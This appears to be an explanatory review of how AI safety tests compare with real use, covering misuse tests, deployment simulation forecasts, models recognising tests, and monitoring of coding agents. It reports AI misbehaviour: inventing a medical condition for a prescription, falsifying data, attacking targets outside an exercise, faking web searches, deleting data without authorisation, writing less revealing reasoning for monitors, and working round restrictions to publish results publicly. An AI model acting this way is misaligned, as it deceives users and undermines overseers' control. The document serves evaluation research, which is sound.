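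The paper's subtitle refers to "real-world misuse", and the tests did use real phones and apps. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 invented a medical condition to get a prescription from an online doctor. But the researchers wrote the tasks and played the criminal. The agents' success rates, such as 43 out of 50 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, show what an agent can do when someone asks, but not how many people are asking. In the main live tests, a reviewer stopped the last harmful step, such as sending an abusive comment, so the tests can't show whether the app would have removed the comment or closed the account.

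People can also disagree about which outcomes are harmful. Sun and colleagues define misuse as anything whose outcome breaks one of the regulations they chose. About 12% of the original tasks come under "social polarization", which includes arguing against marriage and showing off wealth. Many people would not want a model to refuse those, so a low refusal rate on them is not clearly a safety failure.

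The study's simplest defence is to have a separate model check each request before the agent acts on it. In a test where half the tasks were harmful, one small model caught all 144 harmful tasks and wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless ones. If only 10 in every 100,000 real requests were harmful, the same error rates would produce about 11,100 false alarms and 10 correct detections.

### Where the tests overstate risk and where they understate it

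| Assumption in the test | Likely effect on the estimated risk |
|---|---|
| The audience will listen to the persuader | Overstates the effect of a mass campaign |
| A way in exists and nobody is defending the network | Overstates success in hacking |
| The app will accept the agent's last step | Overstates completed harm |
| The attacker is a novice | Understates help to trained people and state programmes |
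| The danger is a known weapon | Understates help with new compounds |
| The attacker has one fixed target | Understates opportunistic crime |
| Harmful requests look harmful | Understates fraud and disguised work |
| A model that recognises harm will refuse to cause it | Understates what agents will do |

The assumptions that lead tests to overstate risk are mostly about what happens after the model has helped, when an attacker still needs an audience, a way in or a cooperative app. The assumptions that lead tests to understate risk are mostly about who is asking and how they ask. These errors don't cancel out, because they apply to different harms. For example, overestimating the risk that chatbots will sway elections doesn't make up for a biological filter designed with the wrong user in mind.

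The sizes of these gaps are mostly unknown. For persuasion, Velez and colleagues randomly assigned people from one pool to the two kinds of test and measured a tenfold gap, though only on one topic. Nobody has made a comparable measurement for biology, which would require recruiting experts, or for hacking, which would require tracking failed attacks as well as successful ones.

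## Can misbehaviour in real use be predicted before release?

The gap between tests and real use is easier to measure for a model's own behaviour than for what attackers do with it. After a release, the developer can measure how often the model gave forbidden or dishonest answers and compare that with the rate predicted from its tests. OpenAI has done this for several versions of ChatGPT, testing each new model both on hard prompts and on messages from real conversations with the previous model.

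### Hard prompts and real rates

OpenAI publishes a safety report, called a system card, with each new model. The cards include results on "challenging prompts", which OpenAI picked from real conversations because earlier models had handled them badly. These prompts help check whether a new model repeats its predecessors' mistakes. They are not meant to measure how common the mistakes are, and the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

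The difference is very large, as figures for GPT-5.4 from Williams and colleagues show.

| Unsafe content | Share of replies to hard prompts | Share of replies in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 0.014% |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.110% |
| Hate | 5.7% | 0.039% |
| Help with non-violent crime | 0% | 0.011% |
| Extremism | 0% | 0.005% |

The hard prompts overstated the rate of graphic violence about 1,200 times and the rate of sexual content about 60 times, so no single correction would convert the hard-prompt rates into the real-use rates. Graphic violence was the more common of the two on the hard prompts, but sexual content was eight times as common in real use. In the last two rows, the model passed every hard prompt but gave some unsafe answers to real users.

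Hard prompts also cover only the misbehaviour someone thought to test for. OpenAI had comparable prompts for 9 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the study, and all 9 were kinds of forbidden content. It had none for dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search.

Testing on past failures can also make a new model look better than it is. Suppose two models each give a bad answer to a certain kind of prompt one time in ten, at random. If testers keep only the prompts on which the older model failed, the newer one will fail on about a tenth of them and seem much better. Running the older model again on those prompts corrects for this, unless they exploit weaknesses that only the older model has. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that older models scored lower on one test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) because the attackers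 had designed those prompts to beat earlier models.

A few odd prompts can also skew the score on a small, hand-picked set of test prompts. GPT-5.5 scored 86.8% for avoiding hateful content, down from 94.3% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate hateful text, which its rules allow.

### Models that recognise a test

Models can often tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests (413) and which came from real use (333). Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors.

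Li and colleagues measured what models can do when asked, which is different from a model wondering unprompted whether it is being tested and changing its behaviour. Evidence on the latter is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests and then, by adjusting its internal activity, got it to behave in a test as it did with real users. The paper also cites contrary evidence from Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' behaviour changes little when the models say they are being tested, and from Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on it vary independently.

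Some evaluators nevertheless withhold a verdict when a model seems aware of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) because the model so often mentioned being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had similar doubts about GPT-6 Astra. In one of its tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra mentioned being tested in 41% of samples at one reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

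A model that recognises a test may also behave worse. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Astra in simulated hacking exercises. When the rules did not mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. It often considered that the setting might be simulated. If it attacked only because it had correctly concluded that nothing was real, the runs overstate how often it would do so in real use. The institute does not yet know whether this explains the attacks. In earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before breaking the rules, so a model's belief that it is in a test is a weak safeguard.

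### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues' method, deployment simulation, replaces invented prompts with a random sample of what people have recently asked. It has five steps:

1. Researchers draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove identifying details.
2. They cut each conversation after one of the user's messages and delete everything that follows.
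3. The new model writes the next reply.
4. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and another model grades them for each known kind. The share of replies with a given misbehaviour is the forecast.
5. After the release, the researchers grade a sample of the new model's real replies in the same way and compare the results.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for each of the last three models. About half of the 20 kinds were forbidden content, such as help with violent crime, and the rest were mostly forms of dishonesty.

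Replayed conversations look much less like tests than traditional tests do. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label transcripts. It labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of traditional tests. When it labelled a real conversation as a test, this was often because the user was trying out the model or asking for help with homework.

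This was the easiest case, however, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. Before a release, the new model has to continue conversations from an older model. Li and colleagues found that the style of the model that wrote a transcript affects whether other models treat the transcript as a test, and that replacing up to nine messages at the end did not remove the effect.

### How accurate the forecasts were

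The best results are for predicting whether the rate of misbehaviour will rise or fall. Williams and colleagues looked at cases where the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Among the kinds of misbehaviour that hard prompts also covered, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the hard prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six misses involved extremism, where no model had failed any prompt, so they predicted no change. Without extremism, the scores would be 9 of 10 for the simulation and 7 of 10 for the hard prompts. The simulation's advantage is probably real, but 13 cases are too few to say how large it is.

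The forecast and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be perfect. Even a crude forecast will correlate well, though, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others and stay that way from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes the rates had not changed since GPT-5.2. Both had a median error of a factor of about 1.5.

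Williams and colleagues' own test had the same outcome. The results did not support their registered hypothesis that the simulation would predict misbehaviour more accurately than the previous model's rates (P = 0.66). The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its largest errors cancelled out that advantage. The table shows three of its better forecasts and three of its worst, as rates per 100,000 replies.

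| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

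In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast implied that this problem would shrink by more than 80%, but it tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better when rates changed substantially, which is when forecasts matter. Its forecasts were more accurate than the previous model's rates for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and less accurate mainly for those whose rate hardly changed. But before a release, an evaluator can see only which forecasts differ from the current rate, not which rates will change. For GPT-5.4, eight forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's actual rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and the real rate then moved in the forecast direction in five of those cases.

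That comparison is a little unfair. To predict whether misbehaviour would rise or fall, Williams and colleagues compared the new model's simulated rate with the old model's simulated rate, which cancelled out any constant bias in the simulator. The method is therefore better at predicting whether the new model will misbehave more often than at predicting the actual rate.

To compare their simulation with hard prompts, Williams and colleagues converted the hard-prompt results into rates by fitting a line for each kind of misbehaviour to just three earlier models. The simulation was more accurate for six of the nine kinds (P = 0.047). However, the only forecasts they made before GPT-5.4's release, on 6 March 2026, supported neither of their claims of greater accuracy. They improved the simulator after the release and registered new forecasts before looking at the outcomes, which is still a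 fair test. After seeing the outcomes, they found two mistakes in the figures used for comparison, and correcting them weakened the result. They therefore do not treat the final comparison as confirmation.

### Tracing the errors

A forecast can miss because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because people's conversations have changed since the sample. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, Williams and colleagues could separate the two by having it answer messages from its own users in the simulator:

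*forecast ÷ actual rate = (simulated rate on old conversations ÷ simulated rate on new conversations) × (simulated rate on new conversations ÷ actual rate)*

In the first bracket, the model and the simulator are the same and only the conversations differ. In the second, the model and the kind of conversation are the same, so any difference comes from the simulator.

The simulator caused most of the large errors. With a perfect simulator, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so at least a factor of 8 came from the simulator. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software behind ChatGPT. They have since fixed this difference, which is easier than correcting for a change in what people ask.

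Even with a perfect simulator, forecasts could be wrong for other reasons. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, partly because OpenAI adjusts its products after release. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations, which should help if the drift is gradual. Grading mistakes are another source of error, and comparing the forecast with real use after release does not reveal them. A grader that misses half of all cases will miss about half in both the simulation and real use, so the forecast will look accurate although both rates are too low.

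OpenAI now uses the method in its system cards but has found it hard to keep checking the forecasts after release. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that the company could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. For harassment, the GPT-5.5 card forecast about 56 violations per 100,000 replies. The GPT-5.6 card forecast 8.6 for the new model and reported no significant change from GPT-5.5, which suggests that the revised procedure alone had lowered the measured rate by a factor of about six.

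The GPT-5.6 simulation found no calculator hacking. The same result from the earlier simulator would have been weak evidence, because that simulator badly underestimated the behaviour in GPT-5.4. OpenAI tested the newer simulator by replaying GPT-5.5's conversations, and its estimates for dishonesty and similar behaviour were still off by a median factor of 1.5.

### Agents that use tools

Coding agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because they read files, run programs and send requests over a network, and their next step depends on the results. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would risk the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second model to simulate the result of each action. They gave this tool simulator the original session to imitate, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and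 read-only access to some services.

To check how realistic the simulated sessions were, the researchers showed another model pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked it to judge which was real. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, which is close to chance. But the researchers had tuned the simulator against this judge over eight rounds, and a different judge might notice things that this one didn't.

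The method has had one clear success with agents. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast that the model would take serious actions its users had not authorised, such as deleting data, more often than GPT-5.5 did. When OpenAI's staff used the model, monitoring showed an increase of similar size.

The forecast was that GPT-6 Astra would misbehave less than GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated sessions based on 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated sessions, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI removed every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This rules out the simplest explanation, that Astra behaved well only when it mentioned a test.

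Some of the drop in flags could come from less revealing reasoning instead of better behaviour. The monitor flags misbehaviour based on the model's written reasoning, and in OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to write down anything incriminating. However, OpenAI's tests of what Astra does, such as whether it tries to get round a blocked action, also showed large improvements over Sol, so less revealing reasoning is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

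### A version for outsiders

Outside researchers can't sample ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can replay conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. When Williams and colleagues did this with 100,000 conversations, their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat predictions correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more often 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

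*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the analysis to five OpenAI models and found a correlation of 0.65 between WildChat forecasts and actual rates. The WildChat conversations were two to three years old and mostly short, and about 3% of the sample contained only a greeting. Even so, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the actual rates, which is accurate enough to distinguish a common failure from a very rare one and better than one might expect from such data.

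Predictions based on WildChat had errors about 37 times as large for six kinds of misbehaviour closely connected with tools and long tasks, such as falsely claiming to have finished a job, as for the other kinds. Outsiders also can't usually read a model's full reasoning, but hiding it from the grader only raised the average error for dishonesty and similar behaviour from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

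Public data also let researchers compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and used an OpenAI model to judge whether each answer was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's set of invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary conversations may reveal something about how a model would behave when the stakes are high, or that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults. The data can't rule out the second explanation, which is less favourable to both methods.

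### What the forecasts say about misuse

A few of the 20 categories do concern misuse, since they count replies that help with violent crime, other crime or extremism. The rate of such replies depends on the users as well as the model:

*harmful replies = dangerous requests × share of them that the model helps with*

Deployment simulation measures how often the new model helps with harmful requests, but takes the frequency of those requests from the old model's users. Suppose 20 in every 100,000 messages ask for help with a crime, and the old model helps with half of them, giving 10 harmful replies. If the new model helps with only a quarter, the forecast is 5. But if the new model is so much more capable that three times as many people bring it such requests, the real figure will be 15. Harmful replies would then have risen by half instead of falling by half as forecast, even though the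 simulation measured the model's behaviour perfectly.

The simulation ends after one reply, so it does not include users who adapt to a refusal by rewording their request. Williams and colleagues found in early experiments that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts. That is reassuring about ordinary users, who make up nearly all the traffic, but it is weak evidence about the few who persist. Their old messages are also a poor substitute for new attempts, because they developed them in response to a different model's refusals.

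The data leave out many of the places where malicious users are likely to be. The ChatGPT sample excludes business accounts, API traffic, Codex, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who opted out of letting OpenAI use their data. In Anthropic's study of banned accounts, 80% had misused its coding tool, whose OpenAI equivalent is Codex. The coding simulations don't make up for these exclusions, because they use the work of OpenAI's own employees, who presumably aren't malicious.

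Like conversation logs, the forecasts don't cover what happens after the model replies, so they can't show how many harmful answers led to harm. A grader would also miss frauds like the dating-app studio's. Some forecasts instead overestimate misbehaviour. OpenAI notes that its GPT-5.5 figures describe the model alone, and it expects lower rates in the product, which has other safeguards.

### Rare and severe failures

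OpenAI says its experiments can detect failures that occur as rarely as about once in 200,000 messages. Much rarer failures may not appear in the sample at all, but at ChatGPT's volume in June 2025, a failure that occurred once in 10 million messages would have produced 260 cases a day. That might be tolerable if the failure were an insulting reply, but even one case of detailed help with a weapon could be too many.

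Stress tests are better than random samples of conversations at finding rare failures because they include many more dangerous requests. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 contains a certain kind of dangerous request, and the model wrongly helps with 1% of those requests. A random sample of a million conversations would include about 10 such requests and probably no failures. A test with 10,000 such requests would produce about 100 failures, enough to measure the rate and see what went wrong.

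Williams and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by sampling more of the risky conversations and then correcting for the imbalance. In the example, the correction would multiply the 1% failure rate by the one-in-100,000 frequency of the requests, giving one failure in 10 million conversations. This works only if somebody can find the risky conversations in the logs and the test requests resemble those of real offenders. Red teaming is still necessary to test requests that nobody has made yet.

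New abilities also make a model's unprompted misbehaviour hard to predict. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that can work alone for very long periods. During limited use by staff, it took unwanted actions that the company's existing tests had missed. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a technical restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it. In one case, it published a result on a public website despite instructions to share it only inside the company.

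OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that follows the whole session, because a series of steps can be unacceptable even when each step looks acceptable on its own. It then restored limited access. Replaying older sessions might have shown the model trying to get past a restriction, but a tool simulator has fewer examples to imitate when a new model does something its predecessors never did.
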